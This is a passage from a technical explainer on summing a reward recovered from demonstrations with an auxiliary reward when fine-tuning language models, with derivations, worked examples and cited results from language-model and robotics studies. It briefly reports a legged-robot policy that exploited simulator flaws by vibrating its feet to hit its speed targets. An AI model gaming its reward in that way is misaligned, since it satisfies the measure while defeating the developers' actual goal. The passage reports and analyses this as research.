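The two versions of the recovered reward explain the demonstrations equally well, but the call scores higher under one and the guess scores higher under the other. The effect of an auxiliary weight of 1 therefore depends on which version is used.

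The recovered reward's scale also depends on how the demonstrations were made. Suppose the developer samples them from a language model at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. This doubles the gap in log-probability between any two tokens in the same context, so a reward recovered from a model that fits these demonstrations well will also have gaps twice as large.

Rewards recovered from real models vary in scale. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models to avoid toxic text and recovered a reward from each. The average gap in reward between non-toxic and toxic text was about 10 points for the 70-million-parameter model and about 26 for the 410-million-parameter model. An auxiliary bonus of 10 would cancel the average toxicity penalty in the first case but less than half of it in the second. Even within a single training run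 for the smaller model, eight versions of the reward separated the two kinds of text well but scored them on different scales.

### Calculator calls as unfamiliar text

SFT makes demonstrated tokens more likely, so it must make other tokens less likely, whether they are bad or merely absent from the demonstrations. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the marker that opens a calculator call a probability of one in a million, which is a log-probability of −13.8. In the pens example, this would reduce the recovered reward of the courteous answer with a call from 1.8 to −12.0, and the wrong guess would score highest at any auxiliary weight below 14.

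The developer could raise the weight to 15, but that would also magnify everything else in the auxiliary reward. *ARCHER*'s tool reward includes 0.2 for making at least one call. At a weight of 15, that item is worth 3 points, while the difference between the courteous and curt answers is only 1.3. Any small flaw in how the auxiliary reward gives partial credit could then outweigh courtesy.

The penalty on the marker also rests on a mistaken inference. IRL assumes that the demonstrator could have chosen any token, so it treats the absence of calculator calls as evidence that they are undesirable, but the people who wrote the demonstrations had no calculator to call. Freedman and colleagues (2020), cited by Skalse and Abate, found that a wrong assumption about the available choices can be catastrophic.

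Dense-Path REINFORCE subtracts the log-probability from a model saved halfway through SFT, which would remove most of the penalty if both models gave the marker about the same low probability. The remainder depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that no demonstration was meant to set, so even its sign may be an accident. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about learned rewards in general. In situations very different from the old ones, the reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to generalize in one way and not another.

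Rewards computed from probability ratios tend to rely on particular tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, using the same pairs of better and worse responses. One kind compared a response's probability after training with its probability before, and the other computed a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. The ratio-based models were usually less accurate when responses were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting, ratio-based rewards fail on tokens that were absent from training. A calculator call combines familiar arithmetic with new tokens, so it is close to the case where these rewards are weakest. However, the experiments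 used preferences, and rewards recovered from demonstrations alone may behave differently.

A ratio-based reward can sometimes recognize correct responses even when the model is very unlikely to produce them. Razin and colleagues trained one to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It picked the valid route from a pair 99.3 percent of the time, although the same model couldn't produce a single valid route. But every training example compared a valid route with an invalid one, and demonstrations without calculator calls offer no such comparison.

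### Two error bounds

Li, Vu and colleagues offer two theoretical guarantees in *Beyond Imitation*. The first concerns training on an imperfect reward. Let ε be the largest error in the recovered reward for any token in any context, and let H be the maximum number of tokens in a response. If training raises the expected recovered reward by m, the expected true reward rises by at least

m − 2Hε

With an error of 0.01 per token and responses of up to 500 tokens, the subtracted term is 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10. Training could therefore raise the recovered reward by almost 10 with no guarantee of real improvement. In the pens example, switching from the guess to the courteous answer with a call gains only 0.8. Adding the auxiliary reward doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount to the true and recovered totals, so ε stays the same.

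The token with the largest error determines ε, so an error of 5 on the call marker raises the bound on the loss to 5,000. This is far too pessimistic because the factor of 2H allows for a new policy that writes nothing the old one would have written, with the largest possible error on every token. If the marker is the only misjudged token and appears at most once in a response, the real loss can't exceed 5. A KL penalty reduces the risk further by limiting how much the policy changes. The bound is therefore too loose to show that training is safe, though a large value doesn't mean that training will fail.

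The bound is even looser for the reward that Li, Vu and colleagues used in their experiments. If the true reward is log π_SFT, which their equivalence result permits, the training reward differs from it by the halfway model's log-probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5 under the halfway model, that difference is 0.69. The subtracted term is then at least 693 for 500-token responses, which is too large for the bound to explain why their method worked.

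The second guarantee concerns the accuracy of the reward itself:

reward error ≤ (1/μ) × difference between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrator's

The behaviour term compares how often each of them chooses each token in each context. μ comes from a regularizer, a penalty on the reward function that steers IRL towards some rewards over others. The theorem requires this penalty to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as some parabola, and a larger μ means a sharper curve.

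The proof that SFT is equivalent to IRL assumes no such penalty. Without one, μ is zero and the right-hand side is infinite, so the guarantee doesn't cover a reward read from an ordinary SFT model. The squared penalty that Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues add discourages large rewards, but training with it is no longer plain SFT.

The proof also has an internal problem, because Li, Vu and colleagues assume that the policy matches the demonstrator exactly at the solution. Under that assumption, their equations require the recovered reward to minimize the regularizer. If the regularizer is the sum of squared rewards, that reward is zero for every token, whatever the demonstrations contain, and its soft-optimal policy picks tokens uniformly at random. An exact match is therefore impossible unless the demonstrator also picks tokens uniformly at random. Measuring the policy's distance from the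 solution of the regularized problem would repair the proof, but that solution is a compromise between matching the demonstrations and minimizing the regularizer, so closeness to the demonstrator would no longer guarantee an accurate reward.

### Training again on a learned reward

A learned reward can look reliable because the policy trained alongside it behaves well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such rewards could also train a new policy from scratch. The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program compared pairs of short clips using a known true reward, and a reward model learned from these comparisons. A policy trained on the learned reward supplied more clips. The researchers then froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it. They repeated the reward learning ten times for each amount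 of training they gave the original policy, and trained five new policies on each resulting reward.

More training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. The clips from 8 million training steps mostly showed good running, while those from 1 million covered a wider range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to policies that had not yet learned to run. Demonstrations are a more extreme case, because they are meant to contain only good behaviour.

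A simpler test shows that errors can also make unfamiliar behaviour score too high. In a grid with two rooms, the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and some reward models wrongly scored it highly. New policies trained on a single reward model had inconsistent results, and many earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. A recovered reward could, in the same way, overvalue calculator calls instead of penalizing them.

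These rewards came from comparisons in simple simulations, and the harm from extra training did not clearly appear in the grid. Fine-tuning also starts from a competent model instead of a random one, which should keep the policy close to the demonstrated behaviour for longer. An auxiliary reward works against this by pushing the policy towards behaviour the demonstrations don't show.

Joselowitz and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They first trained two models with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward that scored the trained models' outputs higher than the original models' toxic outputs, and used this recovered reward to train the original models again. The table shows the probability of toxic output, in percent, on a standard set of prompts. The last column is for a reward recovered from a model whose training had barely reduced toxicity.

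| Model size | Before training | Classifier reward | Recovered reward | Reward from failed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.38 | 6.71 | 6.15 | 16.51 |
| 410 million | 23.65 | 22.16 | 22.29 | 23.60 |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the classifier, though neither helped the larger model much. With poor examples, the recovered reward made the smaller model more toxic than before. The main accuracy figures also deserve caution. Joselowitz and colleagues report 84.15 percent accuracy for the smaller model's reward, but in their appendix they report that it correctly classified 99.2 percent of non-toxic texts and only 50 percent of toxic ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 74.6 percent.

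This experiment doesn't test extrapolation to a new skill, because the method used examples of both toxic and non-toxic text. Some of the recovered rewards were sensitive to wording, though. When the researchers paraphrased a harmless notice about deleting a Wikipedia article, the classifier's score rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the recovered reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 for the smaller model and from 18.28 to 7.75 for the larger one. The recovered reward for another harmless paragraph changed much less.

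Developers can look for such weaknesses before they train on a reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over the rewards that fit the examples, rather than a single reward. If plausible rewards give a text different scores, the developer has reason to distrust its score, and Bou and colleagues report that this method identifies prompts unlike the training data. A developer could apply the same check to responses with calculator calls. It would not determine the reward's scale, because their formula depends only on the product of the reward and a temperature that they fix in advance. The check can also miss a shortcut that all the plausible rewards share. *Learning from Failures* (2025) builds failure cases into the learning objective to narrow the range of plausible rewards. Using this approach here would require examples of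 the new behaviour going wrong.

### A bias towards trivial text

A reward based on log-probability can penalize unfamiliar wording even in ordinary prose. Wang, Hou and colleagues (*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, 2026) studied this in creative and professional writing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of 20,000 writing samples, then used the other half for reinforcement learning. The reward was the average log-probability per token under the fine-tuned model, so longer answers were not penalized just for having more tokens.

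Averaging does not remove the preference for predictable words. Without an entropy bonus, the expected log-probability of the next token is highest when the model always picks the most likely one. After "I am sorry for your", a model trained this way would move towards writing "loss" every time, even if the demonstrations contain it only two-thirds of the time. Wang, Hou and colleagues call this triviality bias, and saw the entropy of the model's outputs fall during training.

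They also asked three language models to pick out the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. Log-probability gave those sentences a slightly lower average score than the others, −1.11 against −1.08. The proposed correction gives each token this reward instead:

log π_s + 3 (1 − π_s)² log(π_s/π_b)

Here π_s is the token's probability after fine-tuning and π_b is its probability before. The added term rewards tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely, but it shrinks towards zero for tokens that are almost certain. A token that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 still scores about −0.05. One that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.41, compared with −1.20 without the term, so a distinctive word can now score higher than a predictable one.

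With the correction, the best sentences scored higher than the rest, at −0.80 against −0.93. The correction also improved the trained model's results on three writing benchmarks judged by other language models.

| Benchmark | SFT | Log-probability reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Write | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| HelloBench, text generation | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |

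When the researchers dropped log π_s and kept only the correction term, the LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, well below the SFT model's. Entropy still declined under the full reward, though more slowly.

The correction would not raise the score of an unfamiliar calculator call. If the opening marker has a probability of one in a million both before and after fine-tuning, the added term is zero and the marker still scores −13.8. If fine-tuning on demonstrations without calls has made the marker less likely, the added term is negative and the score falls further.

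## What does the model learn when the two rewards are summed?

If training finds the best policy for the summed reward, the model learns the SFT model's distribution with some responses made more likely and others less likely. A short calculation gives the exact change for each response. It also shows that ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards an SFT model implicitly uses a recovered reward.

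### The optimal policy

Let π be the SFT model and r_aux(x, y) the auxiliary reward for response y to prompt x. The log-probability of the whole response serves as the recovered reward. An entropy bonus keeps the new policy, p, from always giving the same answer. Training then maximizes the average, over responses that p writes, of

r_aux(x, y) + ω′ log π(y|x) − α̂ log p(y|x)

Here ω′ is the weight on the recovered reward and α̂ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The symbols come from *Residual Q-Learning*, where Li, Tang and colleagues give the recovered reward a weight of ω. Log π gives that reward in units of α, the demonstrator's own entropy weight, so ω′ equals ω times α. Nobody can observe α, but a developer has to tune the weight anyway and can find ω′ by trial without knowing α.

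The best policy is

π_new(y|x) = π(y|x)^(ω′/α̂) · exp(r_aux(x, y)/α̂) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

α̂ log Z(x) − α̂ KL(p ‖ π_new)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p and π_new agree, so π_new is the only optimal policy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out that the normalization applies to each prompt independently. In theory, then, a reward for one prompt can't affect the answers to another, but in real training it does because all prompts share the same parameters.

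### Three possible answers

The question about 347 boxes of 28 pens is again the example, and the probabilities are invented. The SFT model guesses wrongly with probability 0.70, makes a correct calculator call with probability 0.05, and offers to explain long multiplication with probability 0.25. The auxiliary reward is 1 for the calculator call and 0 for the other two responses.

If ω′ and α̂ are both 0.5, the exponent on π is 1, so the guess and the explanation keep their weights of 0.70 and 0.25. The call's weight becomes 0.05 × e², or about 0.37. Dividing the three weights by their sum, 1.32, gives the second row of the table. If ω′ and α̂ are both 0.25, the call's weight is multiplied by e⁴, or about 55.

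| ω′ | α̂ | Wrong guess | Correct call | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

In the rows with equal weights, the guess remains 2.8 times as likely as the explanation. Equal weights always preserve the relative probabilities of responses with the same auxiliary reward, which is the most exact form of what the proposal is meant to achieve. If nine in ten of the SFT model's answers that call the calculator are courteous, nine in ten will still be courteous after training, however strongly the auxiliary reward favours calls, as long as it scores curt and courteous calls equally. On a request for a condolence letter, where every letter gets the same auxiliary reward, the probabilities don't change at all.

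The result is less reassuring when the new behaviour is very rare. If the SFT model makes the call one time in a million, an auxiliary reward of 1 raises that probability to one half only when α̂ is about 0.07. An α̂ that small magnifies the effect of stray partial credit, as a large auxiliary weight does.

### The KL penalty as a recovered reward

When ω′ and α̂ both equal β, the last two terms of the objective combine into −β log(p/π), which averages to −β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. The objective is then the auxiliary reward minus an ordinary KL penalty. A developer who fine-tunes an SFT model with this penalty is therefore already including log π as a reward.

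Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Residual Policy Gradient* that if the starting model is soft-optimal for some unknown reward, KL-penalized training finds the soft-optimal policy for a weighted sum of that reward and the new one. The unknown reward has a weight of β/α relative to the new one, so the two count equally when β equals α. They apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually includes such a penalty. On their account, the penalty trades the old objective against the new one as well as keeping the model from drifting.

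In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to continue melodies, then added hand-written rewards based on music theory. The other reward was the log-probability of each note under a frozen copy of the network. Their simplest version summed the two rewards with no entropy term, and they noted that it learns a deterministic policy. In the pens example with ω′ at 0.5, the guess would score −0.18 and the call −0.50, so the model would guess every time. At 0.25, the scores are −0.09 and 0.25, so it would always make the call. The model could mix the two only at a weight where their scores are exactly equal.

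Jaques and colleagues restored the variety by deriving other versions from an objective with a KL penalty. Korbak and Perez later argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that maximizing reward alone inevitably collapses a language model's distribution. When the penalty is included, they treat the starting model as a prior belief about good text and the reward as evidence that updates it. In the formula, π is the prior and exp(r_aux/β) is the evidence.

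### What the reward reading assumes

The central assumption, that the starting model is soft-optimal for some reward, holds for any language model, but that reward may not be worth keeping. A KL penalty preserves the SFT model's faults as strongly as its courtesy. If the SFT model invents a fact in one condolence letter out of twenty, the optimal policy does too.

The derivation also allows outcomes that the model doesn't choose, such as a calculator's reply, but only if the starting model is soft-optimal in a setting where those outcomes can occur. The assistant's demonstrators had no calculator, so its SFT model doesn't meet this condition for the reward the demonstrators were following.

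In robotics, the assumption can fail more plainly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used policies that were equally random in every situation, which a soft-optimal policy wouldn't generally be. They argue that ω′ and α̂ needn't be equal in such cases, and in their simulations separately tuned weights scored higher on average. A language model can vary its randomness from one token to the next, so this reason for tuning the weights separately is weaker for text.

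### When the weights differ

In the last row of the table, ω′ is 0.5 and α̂ is 0.25, so the exponent on π is 2. Training squares every probability, applies the auxiliary reward and renormalizes. The probability of the call rises to only 0.20 instead of 0.74, because the call was rare and squaring shrinks small probabilities by a larger factor.

Squaring also applies where the auxiliary reward doesn't. Suppose the SFT model chooses among three condolence letters, none of which contains a calculator call, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The optimal policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.88, 0.005 and 0.11, even though nobody asked for a change to condolence letters.

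Increasing the weight on the recovered reward differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. For example, half of a model's letters might open with "With deepest sympathy" and always continue in the same way, while the other half open with "I remember" and continue in ten equally likely ways. Lowering the temperature leaves the two openings equally likely. Squaring the probability of each whole letter gives 0.25 for the "With deepest sympathy" letter and a total of 0.025 for the other ten, so after normalising, the sympathy letter's share rises from 50 to 91 percent. A larger weight on the recovered reward therefore favours openings that lead to predictable text.

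An exponent below 1 flattens the distribution, which can do more harm than sharpening it. Suppose one good letter has a probability of 0.9999, and 10,000 kinds of nonsense share the rest equally, at one in a hundred million each. If ω′ is half of α̂, the exponent is 1/2, so training takes the square root of each probability. Each piece of nonsense then has a weight of 0.0001. Their total weight is 1, about the same as the good letter's, so about half of the output would be nonsense.

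A developer can end up with unequal weights by accident:

- Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty raises α̂ but not ω′. If both have a weight of 0.5, the exponent is one half.
- Adding log π as an explicit reward while keeping a KL penalty towards the same model counts the recovered reward twice. With a weight of 1 on the explicit reward and 0.25 on the penalty, ω′ is 1.25 and α̂ is 0.25, so the exponent is 5. The commonest of the three condolence letters would go from 70 percent to over 99.

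### Reaching the optimum one token at a time

The formula for π_new applies to whole responses, and there are too many possible responses to compute Z(x). Residual Q-learning reaches the same optimum by working one token at a time. Li, Tang and colleagues designed it for robots, where rewards are discounted and actions can have random outcomes, but the derivation is shorter for text generated without tools.

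Let Q and V be the unknown values under the original reward r, and let Q̂ and V̂ be the values under the combined reward ωr + r_aux. By definition,

Q̂(s, a) = r_aux(s, a) + ω r(s, a) + V̂(s′)

The original reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′). Substituting this and moving ωQ to the left gives the residual value, Q_R = Q̂ − ωQ:

Q_R(s, a) = r_aux(s, a) − ωV(s′) + V̂(s′)

Two unknowns remain. V̂(s′) is α̂ log Σ exp(Q̂(s′, a′)/α̂), summed over every possible next token a′. Since the original policy is soft-optimal, Q(s′, a′) equals α log π(a′|s′) + V(s′), so

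Q̂(s′, a′) = Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′) + ωV(s′)

The last term is the same for every a′. It therefore comes out of the sum unchanged and cancels the −ωV(s′) in the line before, leaving

Q_R(s, a) = r_aux(s, a) + α̂ log Σ exp([Q_R(s′, a′) + ω′ log π(a′|s′)]/α̂)

The original reward and its values have disappeared. The training program needs only the auxiliary reward and the SFT model's probabilities. It starts from a guess for Q_R and applies the equation repeatedly, and the new policy chooses each token with probability proportional to

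exp([Q_R(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s)]/α̂)

The starting policy can come from imitation alone because the update never uses the original reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) relies on this to adapt a policy with an auxiliary reward of −1 whenever an emergency stop interrupts it.

Credit for a calculator call reaches earlier tokens, as a small example shows. Suppose one answer in ten begins with "Let" and half of those make the call, so the probability of a call is again 0.05. Both weights are 0.5. Just after "Let", Q_R is 1 for the branch with the call and 0 for the other. The update gives "Let" a value of 0.5 × log(0.5 × e² + 0.5), which is 0.72, and every other opening a value of 0. The new policy begins with "Let" 32 percent of the time and then makes the call 88 percent of the time. The new probability of a call is the product of these, 0.28, which matches the earlier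 result.

If the auxiliary reward is zero everywhere and the weights are equal, the exponentials in the update add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and so is Q_R. If the weights differ, Q_R is generally not zero, even though there is nothing new to learn.

### The policy-gradient form

Most reinforcement learning for language models adjusts token probabilities directly instead of learning Q values. Wang, Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to this setting by giving each token the reward

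r_aux(s, a) + ω′ log π(a|s) − α̂ log p(a|s)

Training can then use the same kind of update as Dense-Path REINFORCE. The policy p appears in its own reward, so the exact gradient has an extra term, but that term averages to zero because p's probabilities add up to 1.

The entropy term has to include every later token as well as the current one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that some well-known formulations include only the current token's contribution, or count it twice. These formulations don't follow the gradient of the objective above, so a developer can't expect them to reach its optimum.

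At the first step, p is a copy of the SFT model π, so with equal weights the last two terms cancel, leaving only the auxiliary reward. The pull towards π appears as p moves away from it. With unequal weights, a reward of (ω′ − α̂) log π remains as well, and it changes the model on every prompt from the first update.

Li, Tang and colleagues earlier presented residual Q-learning as better founded than a KL penalty, and they compared it with two kinds of penalty. One kind is applied separately at each decision, and its values count only future auxiliary reward. A token can then get credit for leading to a calculator call even if reaching that call requires very unlikely tokens later. The optimum under this penalty differs from that of residual Q-learning, so their criticism holds in this case.

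The other kind of method puts the KL penalty into the reward at every step, as is common in language-model training. The residual Q-learning paper argued that this is insufficient because a policy can stay close to the original in probability and still fail at the original task. But by the paper's own math, residual Q-learning is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of the auxiliary reward and log π, and the KL penalty leads to the same family of optimal policies. The standard training algorithm it used failed on a simulated parking task with either form of the reward, which suggests that log-probability rewards are hard to learn from, not that the KL objective is worse.

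### What an explicit reward can add

A KL penalty towards the SFT model already contains log π, so an explicit recovered reward helps only if it differs usefully from log π. Adding log π itself changes the exponent on π but adds no new information about the demonstrations.

The recovered reward can introduce errors, because a model's log-probabilities may be poor guides to text it would rarely write. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which a smaller model writes responses and a larger one scores every token by its log-probability. With the entropy term included, the optimum is a copy of the larger model. In one run, the larger model reached the length limit in 2.1 percent of its own answers to competition mathematics problems and never repeated itself severely. After training, the smaller model reached its limit in 99.4 percent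 of answers and repeated itself severely in 38 percent.

Before training, the larger model gave its best average scores to the smaller model's overlong, repetitive responses. Excluding responses that reached the length limit from training reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. A run that starts from the scoring model should be safer because it begins by producing the kind of text the scorer would write, but the auxiliary reward then moves it away from such text.

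#### The difference between two checkpoints

Li, Vu and colleagues use a reward that a KL penalty towards the SFT model doesn't contain, log π − log π_half, where π_half is the model saved halfway through SFT. Suppose this reward has a weight of c, alongside the auxiliary reward and a KL penalty of weight β towards the finished model. The same derivation gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_half(y|x)]^(c/β) · exp(r_aux(x, y)/β)

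The middle factor moves the model further in the direction that the second half of SFT was taking it. If that half raised the probability of one letter from 0.50 to 0.70 and lowered the other two from 0.40 to 0.25 and from 0.10 to 0.05, the first letter's probability would rise further to 0.84 when c equals β. Behaviour that SFT had settled by the halfway point has a ratio near 1, so this factor barely changes it and the KL penalty holds it in place.

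This could improve general performance if the second half of SFT was moving in a good direction, but it is no longer preservation. The push gets stronger as β gets smaller relative to c. If c were 100 times β, the optimal policy would choose the first of those letters almost every time.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, tested how far such a push can go. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the difference in log-probability between the trained and original versions as a reward for a fresh copy of the original. With a weight of λ on this reward and a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the original, the optimum is

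log p = λ log π_trained + (1 − λ) log π_original + a constant

A λ of 1 reproduces the trained model, and higher values extrapolate beyond it. The trained model averaged 46.0 percent on four sets of competition problems, while the copies scored 46.5 percent at a λ of 1 and 48.0 percent at 1.25. At 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall. Yang and colleagues attribute this to bias that makes some tokens' log-ratios too large. Responses also grew longer as λ increased.

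The log-ratio between a model trained with a KL penalty and its starting model is better justified as a reward than the log-ratio between two SFT checkpoints. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that when the trained model is the optimum of KL-penalized training, this log-ratio equals the training reward, up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt. SFT optimizes a different objective, so this equality isn't guaranteed for SFT checkpoints.

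Rare tokens are the main hazard. Suppose the probability of the marker that opens a calculator call happens to rise from one in a billion at the halfway point to one in a million at the end. If c is twice β, this ratio of 1,000 is squared, and the marker's weight becomes 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1. If the sensible tokens' own ratios are near 1, the marker would then have about as much weight as all of them combined, even where a calculator is useless, such as in a condolence letter.

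*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) limits this with a hard cap, ε, on the KL divergence from the trained model at each token. The paper proves that if a group of tokens has probability ρ under the trained model, no permitted target can give the group a probability above (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ). For a one-in-a-million marker and a cap of 0.1, the limit is 5.7 percent. The cap would also slow the model in learning a calculator call that we want, since the bound doesn't depend on why a token was rare.

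#### A separately trained reward model

A reward model R with its own parameters can hold information that π lacks. Fanconi and colleagues' critic, for example, learned from incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. This may be one reason why Damani and colleagues found a reward learned from demonstrations generally more effective than a KL penalty. With a weight of c on R and a KL penalty of weight β towards the SFT model, the optimum is

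π_new(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp([c R(x, y) + r_aux(x, y)]/β)

The recovered reward R now affects every prompt, including those where the auxiliary reward provides no signal. If R correctly gives a high score to an unusually kind letter, the new model writes more letters like it, which a KL penalty alone would never encourage.

Errors in R are exponentiated too. Suppose R scores one bizarre letter 3 points too high, c is 1 and β is 0.25. The error multiplies the letter's odds by e¹², or about 163,000, so a letter that the SFT model would write once in a million times becomes 14 percent of the output. With the KL penalty alone, its probability would have stayed at one in a million.

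## What happened when models were trained on both rewards?

Most experiments with combined rewards involve robots or simulated bodies. In those experiments, adding a reward learned from demonstrations often improved performance over a hand-written reward alone, but how much of an existing skill was retained depended heavily on the weight given to each reward. In the closest language-model experiment, the combined method preserved more general ability than four other methods, although its added reward came from preference data, not a hand-written formula.

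### Learning style from recorded movement

It is easy to reward a simulated character for punching a target, but hard to write down what makes the punch look natural. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, learned a reward for natural movement from recordings and added it to the task reward. The name stands for adversarial motion priors. The two rewards had equal weight in every task:

total reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

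The style reward comes from a discriminator, a network similar to the critic in R-AIRL. It examines two consecutive moments of movement. Training pushes its output, D, towards 1 for recordings and towards −1 for the character's own movement. The style reward is

max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²)

A movement gets a reward of 1 if the discriminator takes it for a recording and 0 if it is obviously fake. If the discriminator can't classify it either way, the discriminator's output D is 0 and the reward is 0.75.

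The discriminator's input includes the character's movement but not its task, so one set of recordings can be used for many tasks. Peng and colleagues alternated between training the policy on the combined reward and training the discriminator on the policy's movement. They kept some older movement in the discriminator's training data to prevent overfitting to the policy's most recent movement. They also penalized the discriminator for sharp changes in its output near real recordings, which was crucial for stable training.

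The characters included a humanoid, a T-Rex and a dog, and the tasks included dribbling a football and crossing obstacles. The humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although nobody specified when to switch from walking to punching.

This style reward is not strictly a recovered reward, because it depends on the current policy. The discriminator is useful only for showing how that policy's motion differs from the recordings. If the character matched the recordings exactly, the discriminator's best output would be 0, and everything the character did would receive a style reward of 0.75.

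### A robot that learned from a dog

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a real four-legged robot. The task reward, with a weight of 0.35, measured how closely the robot matched a commanded speed and turning rate. The style reward, with a weight of 0.65, came from just 4.5 seconds of recorded movement by a German Shepherd.

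The researchers compared this with the task reward alone and with a hand-designed style reward of 13 terms, most of which penalized unwanted behaviour such as collisions. Each cell in the table gives the speed the robot reached in simulation, in metres per second, followed by its cost of transport, which is the power used divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower values mean more efficient movement.

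| Commanded speed | Task reward only | Hand-designed style | Learned style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42; 14.03 | 0.41; 1.54 | 0.36; 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82; 8.00 | 0.88; 1.37 | 0.77; 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22; 6.05 | 1.28; 1.40 | 1.11; 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61; 5.18 | 1.67; 1.41 | 1.52; 1.12 |

Training on the task reward alone gave the most accurate speeds, but the robot achieved them by violently vibrating its feet against the ground. This exploited flaws in the simulator and could have damaged a real robot, so Escontrela and colleagues never ran that policy on hardware. A calculator reward has the same weakness, because it measures only one thing and can give full marks to an insulting answer.

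The learned style reward produced the most efficient movement at every speed, even though neither of its two components measures energy use. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot learned to move efficiently from the dog. It also changed gait as a dog would, from a pace to a canter, when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second. With either style reward, the robot matched the commanded speed less accurately, with an average error of about 0.06 metres per second, compared with about 0.02 for the task reward alone.

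These policies learned to move and to obey commands at the same time, so they had no earlier skill to lose. The experiment is therefore evidence about the quality of answers to target queries, but not about whether training preserves behaviour on other queries.

### When the learned reward is not enough

A recent successor replaces the discriminator with a generative model of human movement. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, trained this model in advance and froze it before training the robot. They compute the style reward as follows:

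1. Take the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement.
2. Blend in random noise, which hides small faults but leaves the overall posture visible.
3. Use the generative model to remove the noise, producing a similar but more natural movement.
4. Give the robot a higher reward the closer its own movement was to this corrected version.

The hardest test was tennis, in which a humanoid robot had to return balls to a chosen spot. The part of the task reward for hitting the ball applied only within about a tenth of a second of contact, so the style reward had to guide the approach and the backswing. In some runs, the learned reward also depended on the context, meaning where, when and in which direction the robot should hit the ball.

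The table shows simulation results, including results for SMP, another method that uses a frozen generative model. The last column shows how far the robot's movement was from the human recordings. A value of 1 would mean that the movement differed from the recordings no more than parts of the recordings differ from each other.

| Style reward | Balls struck | Landing error | Distance from human movement |
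|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | 3% | 6.8 m | 9.0 |
| SMP | 2% | 8.3 m | 37.7 |
| FMP | 7% | 6.9 m | 32.3 |
| AMP with context | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| SMP with context | 80% | 0.43 m | 17.9 |
| FMP with context | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

Without context, each style reward made the robot move much more naturally, but it still missed nearly every ball. The policy could earn style reward for any natural movement and rarely hit a ball by chance, so training had almost no successful strokes to reinforce. Training a language model that never calls its calculator would run into the same problem, and a reward for courteous prose would not solve it.

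Adding context helped because the learned reward could then score a backswing higher when one was due. But the generative model had learned from 500 recorded tennis strokes, so the demonstrations already contained the new skill. The chat assistant's demonstrations contain no calculator calls, so a reward recovered from them couldn't guide the model towards making them in this way.

Carrying a box was easier because the task reward gave guidance throughout. Models trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 43 percent of attempts, with wide variation between training runs. FMP raised this to 55 percent without context and 83 percent with context.

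#### Reusing a learned reward

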